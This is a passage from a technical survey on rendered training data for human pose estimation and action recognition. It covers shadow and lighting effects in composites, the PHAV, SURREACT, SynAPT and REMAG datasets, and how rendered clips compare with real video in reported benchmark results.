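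The network's shadows had an average intersection over union of 83% with the true ones, compared with 62% for a simple method that treats the person as a flat cut-out. The cut-out method failed when the light shone at right angles to the camera's view, where the shadow differs most from the silhouette. For people walking, then, most of the shadow's shape can be predicted from the camera's view and the position of the light. The network did badly on a real person bending down, a pose missing from its training data. A shadow probably adds more information in unusual poses like that one. Einabadi and colleagues built the dataset for drawing shadows and did not test whether a pose estimator or action recogniser uses them.

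### How composites fail, and what BEDLAM2.0 does about it

The most obvious mistake is a sun in the wrong place, which makes the person's shadow point in a different direction from the others in the scene. This can happen when the background is an unrelated photograph and the light has to be estimated from it. If the background and the light come from the same panorama, they match automatically.

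Shadows already in the photograph can cause errors even if the new shadow falls in the right direction. In *Shadow Harmonization for Realistic Compositing*, Valença, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that most methods assume a background without shadows, so they darken the ground twice where a new shadow overlaps an old one. In the pavement example, a spot in the shade of a tree would have a brightness of 0.24. A person who steps between that spot and the sun blocks no additional sunlight, so the brightness should stay at 0.24, but the ratio formula lowers it to about 0.10 and the additive formula to −0.06. The opposite error occurs when a rendered person walks under the tree and stays brightly lit, because the panorama recorded the light at only one place. Valença and colleagues correct both errors in outdoor scenes by first finding the existing shadows.

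A shadow computed for a flat plane runs straight across a kerb or a flight of steps, where a real shadow would bend. Einabadi and colleagues avoid this error by computing the shadow's outline as seen from the light and projecting it onto a 3D model of the surroundings, but their method requires that model as input.

Finally, a panorama has no depth. If a real camera moves one metre sideways, an object that was straight ahead at five metres shifts by about 11 degrees, and one at 50 metres by about 1 degree. In a panorama used as a distant background, neither shifts, so the person seems to slide across a flat image.

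Tesch and colleagues designed BEDLAM2.0 around this last limit. They use panoramas when the camera mainly turns on the spot, and full 3D environments for other camera movements. In the panorama scenes, the only light on the bodies comes from one of 94 HDRIs, which the software projects onto a half dome around them. It also turns the people and the camera at random to vary the light and the background. In sunlit panoramas, ray-traced shadows move with the body across a ground plane. In some of the 3D environments, the team varies the time of day and computes the correct sun direction.

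Pose estimators trained on BEDLAM2.0 were generally more accurate than those trained on BEDLAM, but the new dataset also has different bodies, clothes, shoes and cameras, so the comparison cannot show what the lighting contributed.

### RiCS: the same figures with new shading

Jang and colleagues came closer to testing the lighting by itself. They kept SURREAL's motions, bodies, clothes and backgrounds but replaced the shading on the figures. SURREAL's backgrounds are ordinary photographs with no matching panorama, so they trained a network, ShadingNet, to estimate the light from the photograph and shade the figure to match.

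For each pixel of the body, ShadingNet receives the colour of the surface without any lighting, the direction the surface faces, and a map of the directions that the body blocks. The map, called RiCS (Ray-marching in Camera Space), is a coarse record of V from the lighting formula. For every visible point on the body, the software sends out 62 rays at 30-degree intervals and records whether each one hits the body. ShadingNet also receives an encoding of the background's light.

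The team trained and tested ShadingNet on 212,955 ray-traced frames of 38 characters performing 398 motions, each lit by one of eight panoramas. On the eight characters kept for testing, its squared error was 43% lower than that of the best of four other methods. Without the map of blocked directions, the error was 25% higher, but one measure of video quality was 20% better.

For the main experiment, the team trained SURREAL's full-size part segmentation network on the original figures and on the re-shaded ones, with and without fine-tuning on real images. They tested it on real photographs from Freiburg Sitting People and Unite the People. The results in the SURREAL and real-image rows below come from the rerun described in the previous section.

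| Training data | Freiburg, IoU | Freiburg, pixel accuracy | Unite the People, IoU | Unite the People, pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURREAL | 27.1% | 32.5% | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| Re-shaded SURREAL | 38.5% | 49.5% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| Real | 49.8% | 67.9% | 40.9% | 54.1% |
| SURREAL, then real | 66.0% | 78.4% | 48.5% | 60.3% |
| Re-shaded SURREAL, then real | 66.4% | 84.2% | 49.6% | 61.8% |

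Without fine-tuning, the new shading raised IoU by 11.4 points on Freiburg and 10.2 on Unite the People. On Freiburg, that halved the gap to a network trained on real images. With fine-tuning, the gains shrank to 0.4 and 1.1 points, even though the real training sets were very small. Pixel accuracy on Freiburg still rose by almost six points. IoU also penalises pixels wrongly assigned to a body part, so the network may have covered more of each part while also labelling pixels outside it.

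The large gain without fine-tuning has several possible causes, because the new shading matches the background, includes shadows that the body casts on itself, and changes the figure's overall brightness and colour. The team removed the map of blocked directions only when measuring image quality, so it is unknown how much of the segmentation gain comes from self-shadows.

Resolution may also have played a part. ShadingNet works at 128 by 128 pixels, so the team shrank its inputs and enlarged the output to 256 by 256. This could have softened the figures and made their outlines look less cut out. Resizing SURREAL's original figures in the same way would show how much the softening matters. To test whether matching the background matters, each figure could be shaded to suit the wrong photograph.

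The experiment also leaves out shadows on the ground. ShadingNet's training frames included them, but the network shades only the person, and Jang and colleagues list the missing ground shadows as a limitation.

### A comparison with too many differences

*Learning Human Pose Models from Synthesized Data for Robust RGB-D Action Recognition* (Liu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2017) compares SURREAL with its own rendered images, some of which have HDRI panoramas behind the figures. The paper describes the panoramas as backgrounds and attributes the changes in light to three lamps of random strength. It is therefore doubtful how much of the light on the figures came from the panoramas, and the comparison may not test panorama lighting against SURREAL's random lighting.

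The team picked 339 typical poses from the CMU motion capture database, applied them to four body types, and rendered each pose from 180 camera positions spread over a hemisphere. They trained two networks to recognise the poses, one in colour images and one in depth images. To recognise actions in real video, they ran a network on each frame, summarised how its internal features changed over time, and trained a simple classifier on the summaries. The training and test videos showed the actions from different viewpoints. The two test collections were UWA3D, which has 30 actions, and one from Northwestern University and UCLA, which has 10.

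Before the comparison with SURREAL, the team refined their images with a generative adversarial network. In this method, one network edits the rendered images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the first improves until the second can no longer do so reliably. Liu and colleagues name this refinement as one of the differences between their data and SURREAL. They also report scores without it:

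| Test | SURREAL | Own images, unrefined | Own images, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWA3D, colour | 67.4% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| UWA3D, depth | 72.1% | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| Northwestern-UCLA, colour | 74.4% | 76.4% | 77.8% |
| Northwestern-UCLA, depth | 77.4% | 78.4% | 79.7% |

On UWA3D, the colour images were 2.7 points behind SURREAL before refinement and beat it only afterwards. The depth results are even harder to explain by lighting. Depth images record distance and contain no light, colour or background, yet the new data also beat SURREAL on them, by 2.7 and 2.3 points after refinement.

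Liu and colleagues attribute their dataset's advantage over SURREAL to its camera positions. On the most difficult viewpoint in UWA3D, their colour images led SURREAL by 7.4 points and their depth images by 8.9, far more than on average. The two datasets also differ in their bodies, clothes and choice of poses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the panoramas.

### Realistic to people, useful for training

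The refinement step raised accuracy by 1.0 to 3.3 points, which shows that images can become more useful for training without looking much more realistic to a person. It changed the colour images mainly along the edges of the body and made them slightly less sharp. In the depth images, it added noise along the outline and made other changes that the team found hard to see. A viewer judging realism would probably notice the face, the clothes and the shadow on the floor before the sharpness of an outline.

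Crude rendered images can also work well when real images supply what they lack. *Cross-Domain Complementary Learning Using Pose for Multi-Person Part Segmentation* (2019) describes training on 17,211 rendered frames of people in a plain, empty room. According to the paper, photorealism matters less in its method because the network learns about backgrounds from real images in the same training.

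Ebadi, Dhakad and colleagues (2022), in *PSP-HDRI+*, made more elaborate images, lit partly by panoramas and with a sun whose position varies. They placed people and random solid shapes together in the middle of the panorama, without trying to copy real situations. After training on 245,000 of these images and fine-tuning on 641 real ones, a network scored 46.0 out of 100 for locating joints, compared with 21.9 for a network first trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs. Most of this advantage disappeared with 64,115 real images, when the scores were 63.5 and 62.4.

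Ebadi and colleagues also improved the data without changing how the images looked. A network trained only on rendered images scored 6.6 on real photographs. The score rose to 10.1 after they deleted very small figures from the labels and removed joint labels at random, to match what human labellers tend to mark. In their main set of comparisons, they varied the labels, the animations and the objects in front of people, but not the lighting or shadows.

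The closest test of bounced light uses industrial parts instead of people. *The Power of Light* (2026) reports training an object detector on rendered images of eight parts and testing it on real photographs. One comparison added only a white floor outside the camera's view, which reflected the ceiling light up onto the parts. The detector's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 60.9% in dim light and by 1.7 points in medium light, but fell by 1.0 point in bright light. Another comparison surrounded the parts with a whole factory, adding many more reflections without changing the visible background. Accuracy stayed the same in dim light, rose by 0.7 points in medium light and fell by 5.3 points in bright light.

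Much larger gains, of up to 15.6 points, appeared only when the visible background changed along with the light. Even the gain from the white floor may come simply from the floor brightening a dim image. The study ran one experiment for each of its 18 conditions, so there is no way to tell from it how much the scores would vary if the detector were retrained, and differences of about a point may be due to chance.

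*The Power of Light* also describes two earlier experiments. In one, HDRI lighting gave slightly better detection of industrial blades than point lights did. In the other, a car detector was much less accurate when all its training images had the same lighting. Varied lighting may therefore matter at least as much as realistic lighting, though neither experiment involved people.

### Testing shadows on their own

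A brief search found no study that switches cast shadows or global illumination on and off in training data of people, but the experiment would not be difficult. A team would render one set of motion capture clips with fixed bodies, clothes, panoramas and cameras, and save the ground shadow as a separate layer. Adding or omitting that layer would give two training sets that are otherwise identical, including their labels. A second switch would remove the shadows that the body casts on itself by setting V to 1 whenever the body blocks its own light. Combining the two switches would give four training sets.

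A fifth set, with the ground shadow pointing in the wrong direction, would show whether a network uses the shadow's geometry or merely benefits from a dark patch near the feet. The team could also turn bounced light on and off separately, as long as they kept the average brightness constant. They would have to train each network several times from different random starting points to see whether the differences between sets exceed those between runs.

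The test should use real video, sorted into sunny, overcast and indoor scenes. If shadows help a network judge contact with the ground, the improvement should appear mainly in sunny clips, in the estimated height of the feet and in actions such as jumping. The team should measure the improvement again after fine-tuning on real video, because most of the IoU gain from re-shading SURREAL disappeared after that step. 3DVHshadow already stores its shadows separately, but it contains only still images of people walking, so it could not show whether shadows help with jumps, falls or other actions in which the feet leave the ground.

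## PHAV and SURREACT: rendered videos with action labels

Training an action recogniser requires clips labelled by action, but motion capture collections seldom have clean labels because most were made to capture a variety of poses. The CMU database behind SURREAL sorts its 2,605 sequences into 23 subcategories and describes each sequence in a few words, but does not mark where an action begins or ends. Varol, Laptev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Synthetic Humans for Action Recognition from Unseen Viewpoints* that even a collection recorded with labels in mind covers only the actions on its list. *Creating a Large-scale Synthetic Dataset for Human Activity Recognition* (2020) describes rendering one such collection, MoVi, in which 90 people perform 21 actions. By comparison, Kinetics, a widely used collection of labelled web videos, covers 700 actions.

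PHAV avoided the problem by starting with a list of actions and building movements to match. SURREACT instead extracted movements from real videos that already had labels.

### PHAV: the label comes first

PHAV (Procedural Human Action Videos) first appeared in 2017. *Generating Human Action Videos by Coupling 3D Game Engines* (de Souza, Gaidon and colleagues, 2019) describes it more fully. The dataset has 39,982 clips totaling about 55 hours, with more than 1,000 clips for each of 35 actions. Two engineers spent about two months programming the generator in the Unity game engine, and generating the dataset then took three days on four gaming graphics cards.

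The generator has a library of 859 motion capture sequences and three animations made by artists. It picks an action, then searches the short descriptions of these motions for matching words, so "walk" brings up the walking sequences.

This works for 21 of the actions, such as clapping, climbing stairs and swinging a golf club. De Souza's team defined the other 14 by rules. They tied together the hands of two walking characters for "walk holding hands" and disabled some of a character's muscles for "limp". For "car hit", a car runs into a character that may be walking, running or clapping, and the physics engine computes the fall.

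The team wrote the whole generator as a probability model. In simplified form, the chance of producing a particular video is

P(H) × P(A) × P(B | A) × P(L | B) × P(V | A) × P(E | A) × P(C | A, E) × P(D) × P(W).

A is the action and H is one of 20 characters. B is the motion from the library, L is the length of the clip (1 to 10 seconds) and V is how the program alters the motion. E is the environment, C the camera, D the time of day and W the weather. The vertical bar means "given", so in P(C | A, E) the choice of camera depends on the action and the environment. For instance, an indoor camera works only in the house, and a close-up camera only for brushing hair. Character, time of day and weather do not depend on the action, so a network cannot use them to guess the label.

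The main camera is attached to the character by two virtual springs, so it can lag behind or swing, and the character does not always stay in the middle of the picture. Because the camera is a physical object in the scene, it avoids passing through walls.

### Changing a movement without changing its label

If PHAV replayed its 862 motions unchanged, each would appear about 46 times. To vary them, the generator turns the character into a ragdoll, a physical simulation of 15 linked body parts with limits on strength and joint angles. For each action, the team separated the essential parts from those that can move differently without changing the label. In a wave, for example, the waving arm would be essential but the legs would not.

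The program then treats each clip in one of five ways. It may leave the motion unchanged, disturb some of the free parts with a small oscillating pull, weaken the character so that it seems to struggle, replace the movement of the free parts with movement from another sequence, or have the character handle an object.

Some of the videos are absurd. In one, a small character brushing its hair seems to be dancing, and in another a character goes through a wall. The team checked a random 1% of the videos and estimated that fewer than 10% had such faults. An earlier version of the dataset had about twice as many, yet networks trained with it reached the same final accuracy on real video. A moderate number of faulty clips therefore seems to do little harm when the training data also includes real clips.

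### Adding PHAV to real video

De Souza and colleagues tested PHAV with a temporal segment network (TSN), which takes short snippets from three parts of a video and averages its predictions for them. One half of the network processes colour frames and the other optical flow. The real data came from UCF101, which covers 101 actions in YouTube videos, and HMDB51, which covers 51 actions, mostly in films and web videos.

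PHAV's actions differ from those in the real datasets, so the team gave the network two output layers, one for real actions and one for rendered ones, on top of shared internal layers. Every block of 32 training clips had 22 real clips and 10 rendered ones. The network minimised

0.69 × (error on real clips) + 0.31 × (error on rendered clips),

where the weights are the two shares of the block. The shared layers learned from both kinds of clip.

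The team also reduced the real training data to see when PHAV helps most. These are the accuracies on the first of each dataset's three standard splits into training and test clips:

| Real training clips used | HMDB51, real only | HMDB51, with PHAV | UCF101, real only | UCF101, with PHAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 12.7% | 25.9% | 27.7% |
| 5% | 30.7% | 37.3% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 49.7% | 80.9% | 84.4% |
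| 25% | 54.8% | 60.7% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| 50% | 62.9% | 65.8% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| 100% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 92.8% | 93.3% |

At 1%, there are fewer real clips than actions, which explains the very low scores in the top row. On UCF101, the benefit of adding PHAV peaks at 3.5 points and nearly disappears once half the real clips are used. It lasts longer on HMDB51, where training on half the real clips plus PHAV came within two points of training on all the real clips alone. De Souza and colleagues attribute this partly to HMDB51's smaller size and partly to the actions it shares with PHAV, which include all 21 taken directly from the motion library.

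They also conclude that the rendered actions do not have to match the real ones. Their results only partly support this, because the actions that improved most tended to have a counterpart in PHAV, such as throwing, jumping and pushing. Pre-training on real video already gave better results at the time. I3D, a different network, reached 80.2% on HMDB51 after training on Kinetics.

Ballout, Tuqan and colleagues (2020), in *The benefits of synthetic data for action categorization*, questioned whether PHAV's elaborate scenes were necessary. They rendered about 8,500 clips of characters with no background and gave the network only the optical flow. Accuracy on HMDB51 rose from 68.5% to 72.4%. With about 4,000 clips, adding backgrounds and colour made little difference (72.3% with them, 71.8% without). Their clips covered 38 of the 51 actions, far more than PHAV's did, and they added an extra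 stream to the network, averaging its predictions with those of the other streams. Either change could account for some of the gain.

Their rendered clips did less well when used alone. A network trained on 5,000 of them scored 52.7% on 25 actions from UCF101, compared with 96.7% for a network trained on the real clips.

### SURREACT: labels borrowed from real video

PHAV needs a new search pattern or rule for every new action, whereas SURREACT (Synthetic hUmans for REal ACTions) takes its labels from real videos that are already labelled. The team ran a pose estimator on these videos to get SMPL pose parameters for each frame, smoothed them to reduce jitter, and used them to animate new bodies with SURREAL's painted clothes and random lighting. They rendered every movement from eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and gave each rendered clip the label of the original. The backgrounds came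 from empty parts of the real footage.

This design suits cases where the camera angle changes. If a care home adds a camera on a different wall, a recogniser trained on the old camera's view may fail, and someone would have to label new footage. Varol and colleagues simulated this problem with NTU RGB+D, a laboratory dataset of 60 actions filmed by three cameras at once. They trained a network only on videos of people facing the camera, then tested it on other people seen from the front, at 45 degrees and from the side.

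| Training clips | Front | 45 degrees | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, front | 86.9% | 74.5% | 53.6% |
| Rendered, eight directions | 58.1% | 52.8% | 45.3% |
| Real, front + rendered | 89.7% | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Real, side | 52.3% | 71.2% | 85.4% |

The rendered clips raised accuracy on side views by 15.4 points, about half of what real side-view footage would have added. Re-rendering existing recordings also helped more than filming more clips from the front. With 100 real front-view clips per action, the network scored 49.0% on side views. Increasing that to about 220 clips raised the score to 53.6%, while re-rendering the original 100 raised it to 64.7%.

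The team got another large gain, without rendering anything, by changing which frames they fed the network. At first they used 16 consecutive frames from each clip. When they instead picked 16 frames at random moments and kept them in order, the side-view score for real training data rose from 42.9% to 53.6%. All the scores in the table include this change.

On UESTC, a dataset of 40 actions filmed from eight directions, the team trained on one direction at a time and tested on the other seven. The rendered clips raised average accuracy from 49.4% to 66.4%. For a network trained on front views, accuracy improved most on the two hardest directions, from 25.9% to 62.8% and from 27.6% to 58.3%. On NTU's standard tests, where the real training data already includes several viewpoints, the gain was one percentage point or less.

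A system could also skip rendering and recognise actions directly from the estimated poses. Varol and colleagues tried this with a network designed for skeletons. On front views, it scored 75.6%, compared with 58.1% for the network trained only on rendered clips. On side views, it scored lower, at 36.2% compared with 45.3%. One likely reason for the lower side-view score is that the skeleton network also needs a good pose estimate from the test video, which is harder to get from the side. SURREACT uses the pose estimator only on the front-view training clips.

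### One real example per action

The team then tried web videos, where pose estimation fails more often because of blur, crowds and fast movement. They chose 15 Kinetics actions that people can recognise from movement, such as jogging, hugging and push-ups, and took one training video of each. From these they rendered 75 clips, five viewpoints per video. They then took a network already trained on 200 other Kinetics actions and trained only its last layer.

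Training on the 15 real videos alone gave 26.2% accuracy on 725 test clips, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. Adding the rendered clips raised accuracy to 32.7%. Training on the rendered clips alone gave 9.4%.

The gain depended on placing the figures over moving footage from unrelated Kinetics videos. Over still photographs, the score was 26.3%, almost the same as with no rendered clips. The moving backgrounds may have taught the network to ignore whatever happens behind the person. If so, pasting cutouts of the real performer over the same footage might also have worked. The result also comes from a single choice of 15 training videos, and Varol and colleagues warn that one failed pose estimate would spoil the rendered clips for a whole action.

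### More bodies or more movements?

Varying the movements in SURREACT's clips also improved accuracy more than varying their appearance. In one experiment, the team trained a model only on rendered clips and tested it on real side views. With 10 recordings per action, each rendered once from every direction, accuracy was 25.2%. Rendering each recording six times, with new bodies, clothes and lighting, raised it to 26.2%. With the same number of clips made from 60 different recordings per action, each rendered once, accuracy reached 38.8%.

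New recordings cost money, so the team also tried to create new movements from the old ones. Averaging two people's versions of the same action, after aligning them in time, gave 26.9% accuracy. A simpler method, adding a small random rotation to each joint and keeping it constant throughout the clip, as if the person held their elbows slightly further out, gave 31.5%. This closed over a third of the accuracy gap between 10 recordings and 60. When they drew a new random rotation for every frame, the body shook and accuracy fell to 21.4%.

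PHAV's generator alters its motions in more complicated ways, but de Souza and colleagues did not measure how much each kind of change contributed.

### What motion recovered from video loses

Marker-based capture records the performer's position in the room. A single video does not determine that position, because a tall person far away can look the same as a short person nearby. Varol and colleagues estimated distance from the apparent size of the body:

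distance = 500 ÷ (0.5 × image width × estimated scale),

where 500 is an assumed focal length. If the estimated scale wobbles by 5% from frame to frame, a person standing 5 metres away jumps back and forth by about 25 cm.

These jumps hurt accuracy more than leaving out depth did. When the team trained only on rendered clips, with 10 recordings per action, accuracy on real front views was 21.0% if the figures moved in all three dimensions and 26.8% if depth was ignored. It rose to 28.5% when the team also fixed single figures to the centre of the image and let figures move only in scenes with several people. In the final dataset, therefore, a single figure stays in the same place even when jumping or walking.

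The network trained on rendered clips also had trouble with fine movements. It confused clapping with rubbing hands together, and reading with writing. SMPL bodies cannot move their fingers, so better body tracking would solve only part of the problem.

The rendered clips contain no objects. On side views, the network trained only on these clips scored 55.9% for actions that involve just the body and 33.0% for those that involve an object. Marker data for the body alone would also lack objects, because a cup or telephone needs its own markers.

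Better pose estimators reduce the losses. Most of SURREACT used the HMMR estimator, which gave 67.1% on side views when combined with real clips. Its successor, VIBE, gave 69.0%. VIBE also depends on motion capture, because its training penalises movements that look different from those in AMASS. Varol and colleagues did not render marker-based recordings of the same actions for comparison, but Panev and colleagues later did.

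### SynAPT: can rendered clips replace real pre-training?

PHAV and SURREACT both worked best alongside real clips of the actions that the network had to recognise. In *How Transferable are Video Representations Based on Synthetic Data?*, Kim, Mishra and colleagues (2022) asked whether rendered clips could replace real ones in pre-training, when a network learns general features before training for a particular task. Their benchmark is called SynAPT (Synthetic Action Pre-training and Transfer).

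They combined PHAV and SURREACT with SynADL, a dataset of older people's daily activities. SynADL gets its action labels in the most direct and laborious way, through motion capture of 100 people performing a fixed list of 55 actions. It contains 462,000 clips rendered from these recordings in the Unreal Engine, using 15 characters in four furnished houses.

After merging overlapping actions, Kim's team had 150 actions with 1,000 clips each. They cut Kinetics down to the same size, pre-trained one copy of a network on each set, and fine-tuned both copies on six real datasets.

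They suspected that the results would depend on how far a dataset can be solved without watching the movement. A violin in the picture gives away "playing violin", for example. To measure this, they took a network trained on ImageNet photographs, froze it, and trained a simple classifier on its features to name the action. They then calculated

bias = log₂(accuracy of the classifier ÷ accuracy of guessing).

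The classifier scored 65.3% on UCF101, where guessing among the 101 actions would score 1.0%. This is about 66 times better than guessing, which gives a bias of 6.0. On UAV-Human, a set of drone videos, the classifier is only four times better than guessing, so the bias is 2.0.

The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning for the TSN network, with the most biased dataset first:

| Real dataset | Content | Bias | Pre-trained on Kinetics | Pre-trained on rendered clips | No pre-training |
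|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | YouTube videos | 6.0 | 86.2% | 83.4% | 48.4% |
| HMDB51 | Films and web videos | 4.3 | 57.5% | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Mini-SSV2 | Hands moving objects | 3.6 | 48.5% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| Diving48 | Competitive dives | 2.4 | 62.8% | 63.5% | 15.9% |
| IkeaFA | Furniture assembly | 2.1 | 42.1% | 42.7% | 32.3% |
| UAV-Human | Drone videos | 2.0 | 32.5% | 35.6% | 2.2% |

Pre-training on rendered clips was far better than no pre-training on every dataset. Kinetics did better than rendered clips on the two most biased datasets, and rendered clips did better on the other four. Some of these differences are tiny. The IkeaFA scores are consistent with a test set of 164 clips, which would mean the rendered data won by a single clip. Still, the winner was the same on all six datasets with two other networks, I3D and R(2+1)D. Results with a fourth, TimeSformer, differed only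 on Diving48, where Kinetics was ahead by 1.5 points.

The difference between the two kinds of pre-training is harder to see after fine-tuning. When Kim and colleagues froze the pre-trained TSN network and trained only a final layer, it scored 69.9% on UCF101 with Kinetics pre-training and 28.0% with rendered clips. On Mini-SSV2, the rendered clips did better, by 12.8% to 8.6%. In the same test, TimeSformer had a much smaller gap on UCF101, with 89.4% for Kinetics and 82.1% for rendered clips. TimeSformer had already learned from ImageNet photographs before either kind of video pre-training. This suggests that rendered clips mainly fail to teach a network what objects and places look like, and that photographs can teach much of what is missing.

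Overlap between the rendered and real actions does not explain the pattern well. According to the *Supplementary Materials* by Kim, Mishra and colleagues, 25 of HMDB51's 51 actions also appear in the rendered set and only 11 in the Kinetics subset, yet Kinetics did better. The team also ranked HMDB51's actions by how easily the ImageNet classifier recognised them, then formed eight groups of 25. Kinetics had a smaller advantage on groups that depended less on objects and scenery. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of six datasets, which differ in many other ways.

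Kim's team present rendered video as a way to avoid the privacy and copyright problems of web footage. SynAPT only partly achieves that, because SURREACT takes its movements and backgrounds from real recordings, although these are of volunteers in a laboratory. A follow-up, *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans* (2023), combines the same rendered clips with No-Human Kinetics, real footage with the people removed. This footage can supply the scenery that the rendered clips lack.

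### Newer generators

*NOVAction23* (2024) introduces a Unity dataset of 25,415 clips with 20 actions and 1,105 characters. Its generator starts with four versions of each animation, fast or slow and with the arms wide or close to the body, and blends them in random proportions to produce a new movement for every clip.

In the main experiment, a pose estimator converted every video to joint movements. Adding the rendered data to real NTU clips raised accuracy from 40% to 75% on 100 YouTube videos of five actions. A network trained on the rendered data alone scored 74% on these videos from joints but only 35% from colour frames. Much of the domain gap on this small test therefore seems to come from how the clips look. In a comparison using colour frames and only three of the YouTube actions, training on NOVAction23 gave 34% accuracy and training on SURREACT gave 9%.

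In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Video Action Classification Using Unity*, Cauli and Reforgiato Recupero (2024) follow SURREACT in taking movement from ordinary video. They chose video because motion capture is expensive and slow to set up. They filmed gentle gymnastics, extracted the poses with Google's free MediaPipe software, and rendered new people in front of HDRI panoramas. They report clear benefits for a small real dataset of 11 exercises.

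Two developments have since changed what such datasets are for. First, recognisers now need fewer labelled clips. In *The Role of Video Generation in Enhancing Data-Limited Action Understanding*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with a recogniser based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions. It scored 85.4% on UCF101 and 56.0% on HMDB51 without training on clips from either dataset. To reach about the same accuracy, De Souza's network had needed PHAV plus a tenth of the real clips for UCF101, and PHAV plus between a tenth and a quarter of them for HMDB51.

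Li's team improved on this with clips from a text-to-video model, which needs no motion capture because the prompt names the action. Scores rose to 61.0% on HMDB51 and 86.5% on UCF101. The generated clips were less varied than real ones, so the team had a language model write 16 descriptions of suitable people and four of suitable places for each action.

In another new use of game engines, the computer logs each action as it happens, so nobody has to label the video. *Building Pretraining Data for World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Unreal Engine system that records the control inputs behind every movement and renders the video afterwards. Wang's team use the clips to train video generators that respond to a user's controls. *WorldRover* (2026) mentions WildWorld, a dataset of 108 million frames recorded from a role-playing game with more than 450 kinds of action.

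## REMAG: rendering method and motion quality compared

Most of PHAV's movements come from motion capture, while SURREACT's come from ordinary video. The two datasets also differ in actions, bodies, scenes and rendering software, so comparing them can't show which source of movement is better for training. Panev and colleagues built REMAG (REndering, Motion, Aerial and Ground view analysis) to vary the source of movement and the renderer while keeping most other things the same. They trained networks on each version and tested them on real footage of the same actions, filmed from the ground and from a drone.

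### Four rendered datasets and a real one

REMAG covers 11 actions. Five are gestures: waving hello, waving for attention, beckoning, signalling someone to move forward, and shaking a fist. The other six involve an object, such as talking on a phone or carrying a shovel. The team deliberately included actions that look alike. A wave resembles a shaken fist, for example, and a shovel on the shoulder resembles a baseball bat.

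For the real footage, 24 people performed the actions on a grass field, in a parking lot or on a tennis court. A drone circled each person at a distance of 15 metres and a height of 11 to 13 metres, while two cameras on tripods filmed from the front. This produced about 17 hours of video.

The team also recorded 26 people in a motion capture studio and filmed 15 of them with ordinary cameras at the same time. For those 15, they had both marker data and video of the same performances. They rendered each kind of movement in two ways, which gave four datasets, as listed on the project page by Panev and colleagues:

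| Renderer | Captured motion (markers) | Estimated motion (video) |
|---|---|---|
| Blender | 11 actions, 26 performers, 31.4 million frames | 5 gestures, 15 performers, 5.0 million frames |
| Neural renderer | 11 actions, 26 performers, 31.2 million frames | 5 gestures, 15 performers, 5.0 million frames |

For the Blender versions, the team transferred each performance to 16 of 32 rigged characters made from scans of real people. An artist rebuilt the three outdoor locations, with ground surfaces reconstructed from real footage. The team lit each scene with one of 13 HDRIs, chosen at random, and took the characters' clothing colours from the real videos.

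The rendered videos therefore show the same places, camera positions and actions as the test footage. This makes REMAG a favourable test of rendered video, because a team that couldn't recreate the place where its system would be used would probably see a larger domain gap.

### How the neural renderer draws a person

The neural renderer, Liquid Warping GAN (Liu, Piao and colleagues, 2019), redraws a person from a photograph in a new pose. It first fits one SMPL body to the person in the photograph and another to the target pose. Both bodies have the same mesh of triangles, so the software can trace each pixel of the body in the new pose to a triangle, and then to the spot in the photograph where that triangle appears. It then copies the colours across to make a rough picture of the person in the new pose.

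This picture has gaps where the photograph didn't show the body, and it lacks loose clothing and hair, which SMPL doesn't model. In the last step, a generative adversarial network fills in what is missing. For each pixel, it predicts a colour P and a number A between 0 and 1 for how much of the pixel belongs to the person. The final colour is

A × P + (1 − A) × background.

Panev and colleagues used a later version from *Liquid Warping GAN with Attention* (Liu, Piao and colleagues, 2020), designed for images of up to 1024 by 1024 pixels, although REMAG's frames are only 224 by 224. Panev's team gave the network Blender images of the front and back of the same 32 characters instead of photographs. They placed the redrawn figures on Blender's backgrounds and added Blender's phones, bats and shovels. The two renderers therefore differ only in how they draw the person, and the neural versions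 still depend on 3D characters and scenes.

### Eleven actions: real and rendered training video

The team trained three networks on the real footage. SlowFast averaged 83.3% on ground footage and 79.3% on aerial footage, one to three points ahead of X3D and MViT, so the team used only SlowFast after that. SlowFast processes each clip at a low frame rate to recognize what is in the picture and at a high one to capture quick movement. All the networks had already trained on Kinetics, so even those that the team trained only on rendered clips had first learned from real video.

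For each test on real data, the team trained on 21 people and held back the other three. They did this with three different test groups. The table shows SlowFast's accuracy on all 11 actions, using captured motion for the rendered clips:

| View | Training data | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Real | 83.8% | 84.0% | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| Ground | Blender | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.6% | 76.9% |
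| Ground | Neural renderer | 72.1% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| Air | Real | 76.9% | 82.1% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Air | Blender | 65.8% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 68.7% |
| Air | Neural renderer | 63.5% | 65.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

Real video beat Blender video by an average of 6.4 points from the ground and 10.6 from the air, and beat neural-rendered video by 12.2 and 15.3 points. The abstract gives the loss from synthetic data as 4 to 8%, but that range fits only the Blender video seen from the ground.

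The rendered dataset had about 17 times as many frames as the real one, so it might have done worse in a comparison with equal amounts of video. But the extra frames mostly repeat the same performances with different characters, and SURREACT had already shown that re-rendering a movement helps much less than adding a new one. The rendered movements came from 26 people, not many more than the 21 in the real training set.

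The rendered clips may also have had an unfair advantage. According to the supplement by Panev and colleagues, 33 people took part in the project, so 17 of them appeared both outdoors and in the motion capture studio. The team write in one place that they trained on all the studio recordings, and in another that they excluded any overlap with the test groups. If they used all the recordings, some networks were trained on the movements of the people they were tested on, and the true domain gap is wider than measured.

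RoCoG-v2, a related dataset, also shows a wider gap between synthetic and real training data for aerial footage. Reddy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Action Recognition*, rendered seven army hand signals and tested two networks on real footage. Training on rendered instead of real clips lowered the two networks' accuracy by 3 and 12 points on ground footage, and by 20 and 36 points on aerial footage. They suggest that a steep view hides some of the body's geometry, which makes gestures harder to tell apart.

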